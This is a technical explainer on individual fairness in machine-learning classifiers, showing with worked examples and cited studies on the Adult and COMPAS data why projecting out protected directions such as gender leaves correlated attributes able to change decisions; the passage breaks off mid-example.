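# Why projecting out protected directions does not make a classifier individually fair

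## What individual fairness requires

Individual fairness requires that people who are comparable for the task at hand, such as two loan applicants with the same ability to repay, receive similar outputs from an automated decision system. One such system is a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into classes. Engineers have tried to make classifiers individually fair by deleting, before training, every direction in the data that encodes a trait such as gender or race.

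In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) trained a small neural network to predict from a census record whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They used Adult, a public collection of about 45,000 US census records on which fairness researchers often test their methods. They then made two copies of each test record, one listing the person as a husband and the other as a wife, and kept every other entry the same, including gender. For about 15% of the records, the network put the two copies in different income classes.

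### Records as points

A classifier works on numbers, so its builders first turn each record into a list of numbers. Each number is a coordinate, and the record is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Age and weekly hours are already numbers, so Yurochkin and colleagues only rescaled them. An age coordinate of 1 means one standard deviation above the average age.

A categorical feature has one coordinate for each possible value, equal to 1 if the value applies and 0 if it does not. Relationship status in the Adult dataset has six values, which *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting* (2023) lists as husband, wife, unmarried, own child, other relative and not in family. Changing "husband" to "wife" therefore moves the point by changing the husband coordinate from 1 to 0 and the wife coordinate from 0 to 1, while the other four stay the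 same.

The classifier is a function that takes these coordinates and returns the estimated probability that the person belongs to the higher income class. A cut-off, usually one half, turns the probability into a yes or a no. Training adjusts the function to fit the known answers as closely as possible. In Adult, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn at least $50,000, so any coordinate that reveals a person's gender improves the fit.

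Protected attributes are traits that should not affect the decision, such as gender, race and age. A correlated attribute is not itself protected but helps to predict one that is. Being a husband or a wife is an extreme example. Weekly working hours are a milder one, as *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) shows that they also depend on sex in the Adult data.

### Why deleting the gender column is not enough

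In the Adult dataset, the relationship column repeats what the gender column contains for anyone listed as a husband or a wife. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, measures this kind of overlap by calculating how much more common each value of a feature is inside a group than outside it. In one illustration, a value counts as a stand-in for a group if it is at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside. Men make up 67% of Adult, so a value meets that threshold for "male" if at least about 97% of the people who have it are men. Sharma's test flagged "husband" as a stand-in for male and "wife" as a stand-in for female.

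It matters that the test checks each value separately, because measures that average over the whole population tend to miss values that are rare but very revealing. For example, mutual information, a common measure of overall association, was higher for the link between US origin and being an Asian or Pacific Islander than for the links for China, India or Vietnam.

Other evidence from Adult supports this. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) reports that a model without the gender column was exactly as accurate as one with it, as one would expect if the other columns already supply the information. Several columns can also jointly stand in for a protected attribute even if none does so alone. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), the protected attribute was marital status, and the obvious stand-in was relationship status. After retraining without relationship status, the model's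 predictions were only weakly associated with marital status overall, but one part of the model still relied on a fairly strong stand-in that combined being 31 or younger, sex, and capital losses below about $1,900.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this problem redundant encoding. The classic case is redlining, in which a lender denies or limits services in whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or are people of color. The lender can discriminate by race using only applicants' addresses.

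### The definition

Dwork and colleagues proposed to state directly what a fair classifier must do, whichever columns it uses. In the form now common, a classifier h is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(h(x), h(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y).

The left side is the distance between the two outputs, and the right side is the distance between the two people multiplied by a constant L. The 2011 paper omits the constant, which amounts to setting L = 1. Yurochkin and colleagues include it, as does *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025).

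The distance d, called the fair metric, contains most of the definition's moral content. It measures how far apart two people are for the purposes of the task, which can be very different from how far apart their records are. Dwork and colleagues formally require only that it is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero from a person to themselves. Two different people may also be at distance zero. For example, a hiring metric in *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) assigns zero to any two applicants who differ only in race. Yurochkin and colleagues prefer to call such people "comparable" rather than similar, because they may be quite unlike each other in ways that should not count. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to choose the metric.

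When there are two possible outcomes, the distance between outputs can be measured as the difference in the probability of a yes. Suppose L = 1 and the classifier gives one applicant a probability of 0.70. The inequality then requires that a second applicant at fair distance 0.05 receive a probability between 0.65 and 0.75. An applicant at fair distance zero from the first must receive exactly 0.70, whatever the value of L, because any constant times zero is zero.

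L sets how strict the rule is for pairs of people at a nonzero distance. A classifier's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the change in output to the distance between the inputs. If two people at distance 0.05 receive 0.70 and 0.40, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, and the classifier fails for any L below 6. If two people at distance zero receive 0.70 and 0.69, the ratio is infinite and the classifier fails for every L. A large L barely constrains pairs at a nonzero distance. Yurochkin and colleagues use a much looser bound of the same type as a technical assumption in their proofs, and point out that most models satisfying it are not individually fair in any meaningful sense.

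The definition also explains why Dwork and colleagues have the classifier return probabilities. Yes-or-no answers are either 0 or 1 apart, so with L = 1 any two people closer than 1 would need the same answer. If a chain of people, each that close to the next, links the whole population, everyone must get the same answer. Probabilities avoid this because they can change gradually along the chain.

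A classifier that gives everybody the same probability is individually fair under every metric, but it is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a constraint and look for the most useful classifier that satisfies it.

Whether the classifier is individually fair to the husbands and wives depends on the fair metric d. If the distance between the two copies of a record is zero, any change in class or predicted probability is a violation. If the distance is small but not zero, some change in probability is allowed, and how much depends on L.

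### Group fairness is a different requirement

Most work on fair classifiers compares groups. One standard, statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group receive a positive decision. Another compares how often the classifier correctly identifies members of a class in each group, such as the shares of high-earning women and high-earning men whom it labels as high earners. The difference between these rates is a group gap. Yurochkin and colleagues compute one gap for each class and report the largest gap and the root-mean-square average.

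A classifier can pass both tests and still treat individuals unfairly. Suppose four women and four men apply for a loan, and a credit score captures everything relevant, so the fair distance between two people with the same score is zero.

| Credit score | Would repay? | Decision for the woman | Decision for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | yes | approve | refuse |
| 70 | yes | refuse | approve |
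| 40 | no | refuse | refuse |
| 30 | no | refuse | refuse |

The lender approves one woman in four and one man in four, so statistical parity holds. Among those who would repay, it approves one of two women and one of two men, and it refuses everyone who would not, so error rates are equal too. But it refuses the woman with a score of 70 and approves the man with the same score, while at 80 it approves the woman and refuses the man. The two people in each pair are at distance zero but get different decisions.

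*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes an employer who interviews the right proportion of a protected group but deliberately picks its unqualified members, expecting them to fail.

A classifier can also be individually fair without treating groups equally. Dwork and colleagues imagine a protected group that makes up a tenth of the population, and a metric that splits everyone into two distant clusters by something like credit score. Nine-tenths of the protected group fall in the lower cluster, along with an equal number of other people. A lender may show better terms only to the upper cluster without breaking the individual rule, because nobody in one cluster is comparable to anybody in the other. Only 10% of the protected group then see the better terms, against 90% of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with L = 1, the difference in rates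 between two groups cannot exceed the average distance one would have to move the members of one group to make it match the other. Individual fairness therefore keeps the rates close when the groups are close under the fair metric, but need not when they are far apart.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a tension between equal outcomes for groups and equal treatment for similar people, so it matters which of the two a method was built to deliver.

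### Orthogonal projection

Applying the definition requires a fair metric that can be computed. A convenient one is available when a protected attribute varies along a known direction in feature space, which an expert may supply or an algorithm may learn from data. Orthogonal projection removes each point's component along that direction and keeps the perpendicular component. The metric is the distance between the projected points.

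Let the records have only two coordinates, and let the protected direction be w = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. Take a person at the point (5, 5). The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the matching coordinates and add: 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The point extends 7 units along w.
2. Multiply w by that number: 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). This is the part along the protected direction.
3. Subtract: (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). This is the part that remains.

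A second person, at (8, 9), is exactly 5 units further along w than the first. Their dot product with w is 12, so their component along w is (7.2, 9.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), the same point as the first person. A third person, at (6, 5), is 1 unit from the first before projection. Projection moves the third person to (1.44, −1.08), which is 0.8 units from the other two. The distance shrinks but does not reach zero, because only part of the difference ran along w.

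With several protected directions, the same operation subtracts the part of the vector that lies in their span, which is called the protected subspace. Applying the operation a second time has no further effect.

Yurochkin and colleagues build a fair metric this way, defining the distance between two people as the ordinary distance between their projected points. In the example, the first two people are at a fair distance of zero, so an individually fair classifier must give them identical outputs. The third is at a fair distance of 0.8 from both.

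### Two measures used in the tests

No experiment can check every possible pair of people, so researchers check pairs that they construct themselves. Consistency is the share of people whose predicted class stays the same when one named attribute is altered in their record. The husband-and-wife test gave the network a spouse consistency of 0.848, which is where the figure of about 15% comes from. The measure counts only changes of class. A shift in probability from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves it untouched, although under a strict metric that shift would be a serious violation. (Zemel and colleagues use the same word for something else, a comparison of each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours in the data.)

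Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each true class, and it is a better measure than overall accuracy when one class is much larger. Only a quarter of the people in Adult earn at least $50,000, so a classifier that predicted "less" for everyone would have 75% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing.

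## How projection works and what it guarantees

Orthogonal projection can be used to measure fair distance, and also to change the data before training. Yurochkin and colleagues tested this second use, which they called "Project", against their own method.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of protected directions.
2. Take their span, the protected subspace A.
3. Replace every record x by its projection Px, where P = I − proj(A) subtracts the component of x that lies in A.
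4. Train any classifier f on the projected records, with the original labels.

New records go through the same projection, so the finished classifier is h(x) = f(Px). The model f can be of any type. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a neural network on the projected records. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

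Step 3 needs care when the protected directions are not perpendicular, because subtracting one component can reintroduce another. For example, with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the record (1, 1, 1), subtracting the component along (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 1). Subtracting that point's component along (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1), whose first coordinate is no longer zero. We can fix this by replacing the directions with perpendicular ones of length 1 that have the same span, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the components along these gives (0, 0, 1), which has no component in A. If the perpendicular directions are the columns of a matrix Q, then P = I − QQᵀ.

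### Where the protected directions come from

The simplest protected direction is the indicator vector of a protected column, which is 1 in that column's coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Projecting it out sets the column to zero for everyone, which has the same effect as deleting it.

Other columns can reveal the same attribute, so engineers usually also project out a direction learned from those columns. Vargo and colleagues removed gender from the Adult records and trained a logistic regression to predict it from the remaining columns. Such a model multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The vector of weights, w, is perpendicular (normal) to the boundary between predicted men and predicted women. The model's prediction changes fastest along w and not at all in directions perpendicular to it. The model predicted gender with nearly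 80% accuracy on held-out records, compared with 67% for always answering "male". The husband and wife coordinates had comparatively large weights.

After projection, w · Px = 0 for every record, so the model with weights w gives everyone the same score. A new model trained on the projected records might still predict gender to some extent. The three protected directions for Adult are w and the indicator vectors for gender and race.

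The protected attribute need not be binary. For a German credit dataset where it was age, Vargo and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict age and used its coefficients as the direction. They projected out that vector and the indicator vector for age, two directions in a 62-dimensional space. Yurochkin and colleagues point out that only a small subset of people needs to disclose the attribute to learn the direction, and that neither training nor using the classifier requires the attribute afterwards.

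When the data don't record the protected attribute, the protected directions can be found from a group of examples that ought to be treated alike. The method subtracts the group's average from each example, then finds the direction along which the remaining differences are largest, then the perpendicular direction along which they are next largest, and so on. These directions are the leading singular vectors of the centered table of examples. Yurochkin and colleagues applied this method to a list of baby names, for a classifier that should respond to every name the same way, and kept the top 50 directions.

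The method works only if the examples differ mainly in protected ways. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound on the error. Let r be the variance along the weakest protected direction divided by the largest variance from all other causes. The estimated projection then differs from the correct one by at most 1/(r − 1), plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If r = 11, the first term is 0.1. If r = 2, the first term is 1, which makes the bound uninformative because two orthogonal projections never differ by more than 1 on this scale. Adding more examples of the same kind does not reduce the first term. For example, if the names on a list also differ in some way that matters for the task, a longer list will not fix the problem.

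### The proof of blindness

A classifier trained on projected records cannot respond to movement within A. For every record x and every vector a in A,

P(x + a) = Px + Pa = Px, because Pa = 0,

and therefore f(P(x + a)) = f(Px).

The proof holds for any f, training data and labels. It also holds if the engineer chose the wrong directions, but then projection removes the wrong information from the classifier's input.

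Under the metric d(x, x′) = ‖P(x − x′)‖, two people are at distance zero exactly when the difference between their records lies in A. A blind classifier therefore gives people at distance zero identical outputs, including identical probabilities. Vargo and colleagues report that their training data often contained different people at distance zero.

Projection also guarantees a perfect score on one common test. Yurochkin and colleagues made four copies of each Adult record, one for each combination of two genders and two races, and counted how often all four got the same class. The ordinary network scored 0.865 and the projected one 1.00. As Vargo and colleagues note, this result is guaranteed because the copies differ only along directions that projection removes. The score confirms that the code works, but it is not evidence about how the classifier responds to other changes to a record.

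### From blindness to individual fairness

Individual fairness also limits how differently a classifier may treat two people who are a small positive distance apart. It measures that distance with the right metric for the task, d*, which may not be the one the engineer built. With two further premises, projection would guarantee individual fairness.

Coverage means that A contains all the variation that should be ignored. Any difference that remains after projection is then legitimate, so ‖P(x − x′)‖ ≤ d*(x, x′).

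On the projected data, f is smooth, with a small Lipschitz constant L, so |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all projected points z and z′.

With both premises, for any two people x and x′,

|h(x) − h(x′)| = |f(Px) − f(Px′)| ≤ L‖P(x − x′)‖ ≤ L · d*(x, x′),

which is the definition of individual fairness.

Coverage would still hold if A were larger than necessary, since removing more directions can only bring projected points closer together, but a larger A makes the classifier less accurate. If A fills the whole space, every record becomes the same point and the classifier must give everyone the same answer. If A is too small, two people who should be at distance zero can remain apart after projection, and the classifier need not treat them alike. Vargo and colleagues acknowledge that their metric is an approximation that does not capture everything about the protected attributes.

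Smoothness can fail even when A is exactly right. Suppose a decision tree that is completely blind to A returns a probability of 0.2 below some cut-off and 0.8 above it. Two applicants on either side of the cut-off, 0.01 apart after projection, receive probabilities that differ by 0.6, so L would have to be at least 60. Applicants can be closer still, so no finite L works for every possible pair. A logistic regression does have a finite Lipschitz constant, which is at most a quarter of the length of its weight vector. If that length is 2, then L is at most 0.5, and two people 0.8 apart can differ by at most 0.4 in probability. But in ordinary training, the weights may grow as long as that improves the fit to the labels.

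*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) points out that any model has some effective Lipschitz constant on a finite set of distinct points, so finding one on a dataset proves little about the model's smoothness. The paper adds that enforcing a bound on the constant can make training very restrictive, and it describes a looser alternative in which the Lipschitz inequality only has to hold near each person.

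Some methods prove a version of each premise separately. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), a data producer trains an encoder, a function that gives each record new coordinates, so that everyone similar to a given person lands within a known radius of that person. A data consumer then trains a classifier and certifies that it assigns the same class to every point within the radius. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) uses the same two steps but obtains its proofs by adding random noise to the inputs, which makes them practical for larger models. Projection provides the producer's guarantee for differences inside A, where the radius is zero, but it does not provide the consumer's guarantee.

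Mukherjee and colleagues similarly write that methods that first clean the data and then train on it work well on some tasks but come with no theoretical guarantee that the resulting model is individually fair. One of the methods they list is from a 2018 paper by Bower, Niss, Sun and Vargo, and Sun is an author of both papers.

### The factor model

Bower, Niss and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes*, justify projection with a model of where the numbers in a record come from. They borrowed it from genetics, where researchers use it to separate wanted from unwanted variation in measurements of gene activity. In slightly different notation from theirs, a person's record is

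x = Us + Vt + e.

Here s holds the protected attributes and t the permissible attributes, which may legitimately affect the decision. The matrices U and V determine how strongly each attribute shifts each coordinate of x, and e is noise specific to each person. The columns of U are the protected directions, and their span is A. In Bower and colleagues' intended application, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, s is race and t is the person's true propensity to choose to commit a crime. The record x contains age, earlier offences and the seriousness of the current charge. Nobody observes t, and it can be correlated with s in the model.

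Since t is hidden, U has to come from what Bower and colleagues call homogeneous subgroups. These are sets of people whose permissible attributes are nearly the same, so their records differ mainly because of s and noise. In a set of words, "waiter" and "waitress" would be such a subgroup. For defendants, they put people who did not reoffend within two years in one subgroup and grouped those who did by the seriousness of their new charges. This assumes that people with the same later outcome had a similar propensity to reoffend to begin with, whatever their race. The assumption would be false if police were quicker to charge one race for the same conduct.

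Given the right A, the guarantee follows in one step. Projection removes the protected term, because PU = 0:

Px = PVt + Pe.

Among people with the same t, the first term is constant and the second is noise unrelated to s, so the covariance between Px and s given t is zero. But if the columns of V also lie in A, the first term is zero and the projected records contain only noise.

Bower and colleagues describe zero covariance as a first-order approximation to conditional parity, the stronger requirement that Px be independent of s given t. The difference matters when real data don't fit the model. Suppose that, among people with the same t, one coordinate of Px is 0 for every man, 1 for half the women and −1 for the other half. Its covariance with gender is zero, but a classifier that approves only values between −0.5 and 0.5 approves every man and no woman.

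Even full independence would be a guarantee only about groups. The representations of two people with identical permissible attributes still differ by P(e − e′) after projection. If one of two equally risky defendants happens to have more recorded offences, that difference stays in the data, and the classifier may give them different scores. The covariance guarantee does not prevent this, and blindness prevents it only if the difference lies in A.

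### Regression adjustment is a different operation

Bower and colleagues recommend projection only when the protected attribute is unobserved. When it is observed, they estimate U by regression within the homogeneous subgroups and subtract Us from each record. The amount subtracted then depends on each person's protected attribute, whereas projection applies the same rule to everyone.

The protected direction is again w = (0.6, 0.8). If belonging to a certain group adds 5w = (3, 4) to a person's record, adjustment subtracts (3, 4) from each group member's record and leaves everyone else's record unchanged.

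| Record | In the group? | After adjustment | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 9) | yes | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (5, 5) | yes | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (5, 5) | no | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Unlike projection, adjustment keeps the difference between the two group members, which may reflect something legitimate. But it also separates two people whose records differ only in group membership. The rationale is that if membership alone adds (3, 4), they must differ in the other things that produced their records. Still, a classifier trained on adjusted records is not blind in the sense proved above, because changing only the group label in a record changes the classifier's input and may change its output.

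When the subgroups are imperfect, differences in permissible attributes bias the regression's estimate of U only to the extent that they correlate with the protected attribute within the subgroups. Large permissible differences can bias the singular-vector estimate even without that correlation, because the method uses no labels to distinguish them from protected ones.

Some papers use "orthogonal" for something closer to adjustment. He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, treat each column of the dataset as a vector with one entry per person and make it orthogonal to the protected column. With one protected attribute, this means subtracting a fixed multiple of each person's protected value from their entry in the column. The altered columns are uncorrelated with the attribute across the population, and their correlations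 with the original columns average 0.993 to 0.994 on three datasets. Unlike Bower and colleagues, they do not compare people within homogeneous subgroups, so they also remove group differences that have a legitimate cause.

### The recidivism experiment

Bower and colleagues tested the adjustment, but not the projection, on data that the news organisation ProPublica had published on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. They kept only the Caucasian and African-American defendants, trained one logistic regression on the raw records and another on adjusted ones, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. They flagged either the top half or the top fifth of people by score, to match COMPAS's cutoffs for "medium" and "high" risk.

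A false positive is someone who was flagged but did not reoffend, and a false negative is someone who was not flagged but did. The error rates were as follows, with two corrections.

| People flagged | Error rate | Caucasian, raw | African-American, raw | Caucasian, adjusted | African-American, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | False positives | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 (printed as 0.9) | 0.09 (printed as 0.9) |
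| Top fifth | False negatives | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Top half | False positives | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Top half | False negatives | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The printed false positive rates of 0.9 cannot be right. The paper also gives 0.9 for the whole population, with a false negative rate of 0.69. At those rates, the model would correctly classify 10% of the people who did not reoffend and 31% of those who did, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 31%. The paper reports 60%, which fits a false positive rate of 0.09. The raw population rate, printed as 0.8, must also be about 0.08, because it has to lie between 0.05 and 0.11.

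The paper's population false positive rate of 0.4 after adjustment, with half of the people flagged, is also doubtful. The raw rates imply that a little over half of those who did not reoffend were African-American, which would put the adjusted rate at about 0.34.

With these corrections, the adjustment did well when the model flagged the top fifth. The difference in false negatives between the races fell from 19 percentage points to 4, the difference in false positives disappeared, and accuracy fell only from 61% to 60%. When the model flagged the top half, the difference in false negatives fell from 27 points to 4, but the difference in false positives reversed, from 18 points against African-American defendants to 15 points against Caucasian defendants. Accuracy fell from 67% to 65%, the same as COMPAS's.

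The design favours a good result on these measures, because removing racial differences within subgroups of people with the same outcome pushes directly towards equal error rates. The experiment did not measure individual fairness, because it did not compare the scores of individual defendants who were alike in the relevant respects.

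## Why correlated attributes still change the decision

Projection would guarantee individual fairness if the protected subspace covered everything the classifier should ignore and the classifier were smooth on what remained. Both conditions can fail even when an engineer follows the procedure correctly. A made-up dataset with three features shows how.

### A husband, a wife and their working hours

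The first coordinate of each record is 1 for a husband and 0 for anyone else. The second is 1 for a wife and 0 for anyone else. The third is weekly working hours, in standard deviations above or below the average. An engineer trains a linear model to predict which people are men, and the model's weights are

w = (1, −1, 0.5).

Being a husband raises the model's score for "male", being a wife lowers it, and longer hours raise it a little. The length of w is √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5.

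Now take one person's record and change "husband" to "wife", leaving the hours alone. The record moves by v = (−1, 1, 0), a distance of about 1.414. Suppose this swap should not matter for the task, so that the correct fair distance between the two versions is zero. Projecting out w changes the swap as follows:

1. Multiply the matching coordinates of v and w and add: −1 − 1 + 0 = −2.
2. Divide by the squared length of w: −2 / 2.25 = −8/9.
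3. Multiply w by that number: (−8/9, 8/9, −4/9).
4. Subtract the result from v: (−1/9, 1/9, 4/9).

Projection shortens the swap to about 0.471, a third of its original length. Most of the remaining difference is in the hours coordinate, although both versions of the record have the same hours.

This happens because the swap is a combination of two other moves:

v = −w + (0, 0, 0.5).

Projection erases the part of the change from "husband" to "wife" that runs along w, but leaves a part equal to an extra half a standard deviation of working hours. In any classifier trained on the projected records, the swap therefore has exactly the same effect on the decision as adding half a standard deviation to the person's hours. This is true of linear models, decision trees and neural networks alike, because the classifier receives only the projected records.

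Suppose the engineer trains a logistic regression on the projected records, and it gives a weight of 3 to projected hours and no weight to the other two coordinates. The swap then changes the score by 3 × 4/9 = 4/3. In a logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 40% corresponds to a score of −0.41. Adding 4/3 raises the score to 0.93 and the probability to about 72%. With a cut-off of one half, the decision changes from no to yes.

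With the same three weights on the raw records, the model would have ignored the swap completely. The difference arises because projected hours are no longer just hours. In terms of the original record,

projected hours = 8/9 × hours − 2/9 × husband + 2/9 × wife.

A weight of 3 on this mixture amounts to effective weights of −2/3 on husband, 2/3 on wife and 8/3 on hours. For any linear score on the projected data, the effective weights (b₁, b₂, b₃) must be perpendicular to w, so b₁ − b₂ + 0.5b₃ = 0. The swap changes the score by b₂ − b₁, which equals 0.5b₃, half the effective weight on hours. This change is zero only if the score doesn't use hours.

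The projected metric puts a wife at distance zero from a husband whose weekly hours are half a standard deviation higher than hers. Someone who defends this as an adjustment for the different hours that men and women typically work can't also put a husband and a wife with the same hours at distance zero, unless the metric also ignores hours.

### The same problem in a real record

When one direction is projected out, the fraction of a change that remains is the sine of the angle between the change and that direction. In the example, the angle is about 19 degrees, so 1/3 of the change remains. The swap would vanish only if w pointed exactly along it, with equal and opposite weights on husband and wife and no weight on anything else.

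One protected direction comes from the gender model, which can put weight on all 41 coordinates of the Adult records except gender itself. The other two are the gender and race columns. Both columns are perpendicular to the change from husband to wife, so projecting them out does not make that change smaller. Yurochkin and colleagues point out that the protected directions do not directly use the husband-to-wife direction.

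Vargo and colleagues expect the fair distance between two Adult records that differ only in whether the person is listed as a husband or a wife to be small but not zero, since the gender model puts comparatively large weights on those two attributes. They conclude that blindness is not enough for individual fairness, because the spouse consistency scores showed that their projected classifiers still used attributes highly correlated with the protected directions.

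### Projecting out the swap as well

If the swap should not matter, the engineer could add v to the protected subspace. This works in the three-feature example, but it also deletes hours. Since w + v = (0, 0, 0.5), a subspace that contains both w and v also contains the hours direction. After projection, the only information left is whether the person is a spouse of either kind.

Projecting out v alone keeps hours and makes husbands indistinguishable from wives with the same hours. However, it leaves the part of w perpendicular to v, which is (0, 0, 0.5). Hours still help predict gender, and the classifier can still use them.

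| Projected out | Length of the swap afterwards | Length of w afterwards | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.414 | 1.5 | unchanged |
| w | 0.471 | 0 | survive only in a mixture with husband and wife |
| v | 0 | 0.5 | unchanged |
| w and v | 0 | 0 | disappear |

With more features, the loss would be less drastic. Adding v to the subspace would delete one weighted combination of the other features that help to predict gender, and hours would be only part of it. But a classifier could then use hours only together with those other features, so changing one of them could affect the decision, as changing husband to wife did before.

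### How useful features enter the gender direction

The problem in the example comes from the weight of 0.5 on hours. Using a dataset in which some features reveal gender perfectly may not prevent this. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the gender model may still put weight on other features.

In the proof's setup, some coordinates depend only on the unwanted attribute and predict it without error, while the remaining coordinates matter only for the task. The proof concerns a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Under mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the same boundary after very long training if a linear boundary can separate the classes. If the task coordinates also separate the examples nearest to the boundary, the classifier gives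 those coordinates some weight, because tilting the boundary increases its distance from those examples.

An example with four invented people shows why. Each person has a profession coordinate, which is relevant to the task, and a gender coordinate, which is positive for men and negative for women.

| Person | Profession | Gender | Distance from a boundary using gender only | Distance from a boundary using both equally |
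|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Second man | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| First woman | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Second woman | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both boundaries classify everyone correctly. The second has the larger margin, 1.41 compared with 1, so a max-margin classifier uses it. The protected direction is then (1, 1) instead of (0, 1).

Projecting out (1, 1) moves a person at (m, g) to ((m − g)/2, (g − m)/2). The first man and the second woman both had a profession coordinate of 1, but after projection his is 0 and hers is 2. A classifier that used only profession would have treated them alike before projection and would now treat them differently. Retraining cannot restore the original coordinate, because the projected records contain only the difference between profession and gender.

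Kumar and colleagues also measured this kind of damage on a set of sentences they built. The task was to detect number words, such as "fifteen", and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. They started with a classifier that did not use length. Then they repeatedly trained a model to predict length, projected out its direction, and applied the original classifier to the result. In one version of the data, the number-word and length labels agreed for 80% of the sentences. By about the seventh round, changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had at the start.

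Because the classifier stayed fixed in this experiment, some of the effect may come from a mismatch between its old weights and the new coordinates. Retraining could repair that mismatch, but the features themselves would still be mixed.

### Small differences and steep classifiers

A more accurate protected direction would leave less of the swap after projection. Suppose the weights of the gender model were (1, −1, 0.02). The swap would then be equivalent to 0.02 standard deviations of extra hours, and its length after projection would also be about 0.02. In a logistic regression with an effective weight of 3 on hours, the score would change by 0.06 and the predicted probability by at most 1.5 percentage points.

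That reassuring result depends on the logistic regression having moderate weights. Training on projected data does not limit the Lipschitz constant L, and a decision tree can place a threshold between any two different values, however close. For two people with average hours, projection moves the husband's hours coordinate to about −0.01 and the wife's to about 0.01. A threshold at zero separates them, so swapping husband for wife can change a tree's decision unless projection removes the difference entirely.

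Such thresholds can systematically separate husbands from wives because people usually report their hours as whole numbers. If one standard deviation is 12 hours, projection lowers a husband's hours by about 0.12 and raises a wife's by the same amount. Among people who work 40 hours a week, husbands move to about 39.88 and wives to about 40.12, while those who are neither stay at about 40. Four thresholds, at 39.5, 39.94, 40.06 and 40.5, separate these husbands and wives from each other and from everyone else. The projected models that Vargo and colleagues tuned for accuracy contained trees with up to seven levels on the German credit data and eight on Adult, so a single tree could hold up to 127 and 255 thresholds, respectively.

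Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) found in *Confound-leakage* that trees can exploit such tiny differences after regression adjustment, a procedure related to projection. They fitted a linear regression of each feature on an unwanted variable and subtracted the predicted part. As an extreme test, they used the label itself as the unwanted variable, so successful removal should have made the label harder to predict.

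Subtracting each group's average from its members' feature values can make the group much easier to predict. With two yes-or-no features from a heart disease dataset, a decision tree with 117 nodes scored 0.74 before this adjustment on a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the adjustment, a tree with only five nodes scored 0.99. The averages differed slightly between groups, so the same original value became a different number in each. If the averages were 0.50 and 0.51, for example, an original value of 0 would become −0.50 in one group and −0.51 in the other, and one threshold between them would reveal the group.

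To check that the adjustment was responsible, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled the features of another dataset, on bank customers, so that they contained no information about the label. A tree then scored 0.52 before the adjustment and 0.98 after it. They also tried unwanted variables that were less correlated with the label, at 0.2 to 0.8, and found signs of the problem in five of ten datasets. They think linear models probably cannot exploit such small differences.

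Projection cannot add information in this way, because it applies the same rule to every record and does not use the group label. But it can leave in information that the record already contained, and the experiments show that nonlinear models can recover information from differences far too small for a person to notice.

Some measures of individual fairness would also miss this problem. McNamara and colleagues measure unfairness as the probability that two people drawn at random violate the fairness inequality. Two random people are rarely as close as 0.02, so a classifier could have many thresholds of this kind and still score well.

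### Curved and joint dependence

So far, the protected direction has captured gender imperfectly, but sometimes no direction captures it at all, because a linear model can only detect features that tend to rise or fall with the attribute.

An attribute's relationship to gender may be curved, as in the earlier example of a coordinate that was 0 for every man and 1 or −1 for each woman. A linear gender model puts no weight on such a coordinate, so projection leaves it in the data.

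Two features can also predict gender jointly when neither predicts it alone. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of people of the following four kinds:

| Works nights | Works in the public sector | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | woman |
| yes | no | man |
| no | yes | man |
| no | no | woman |

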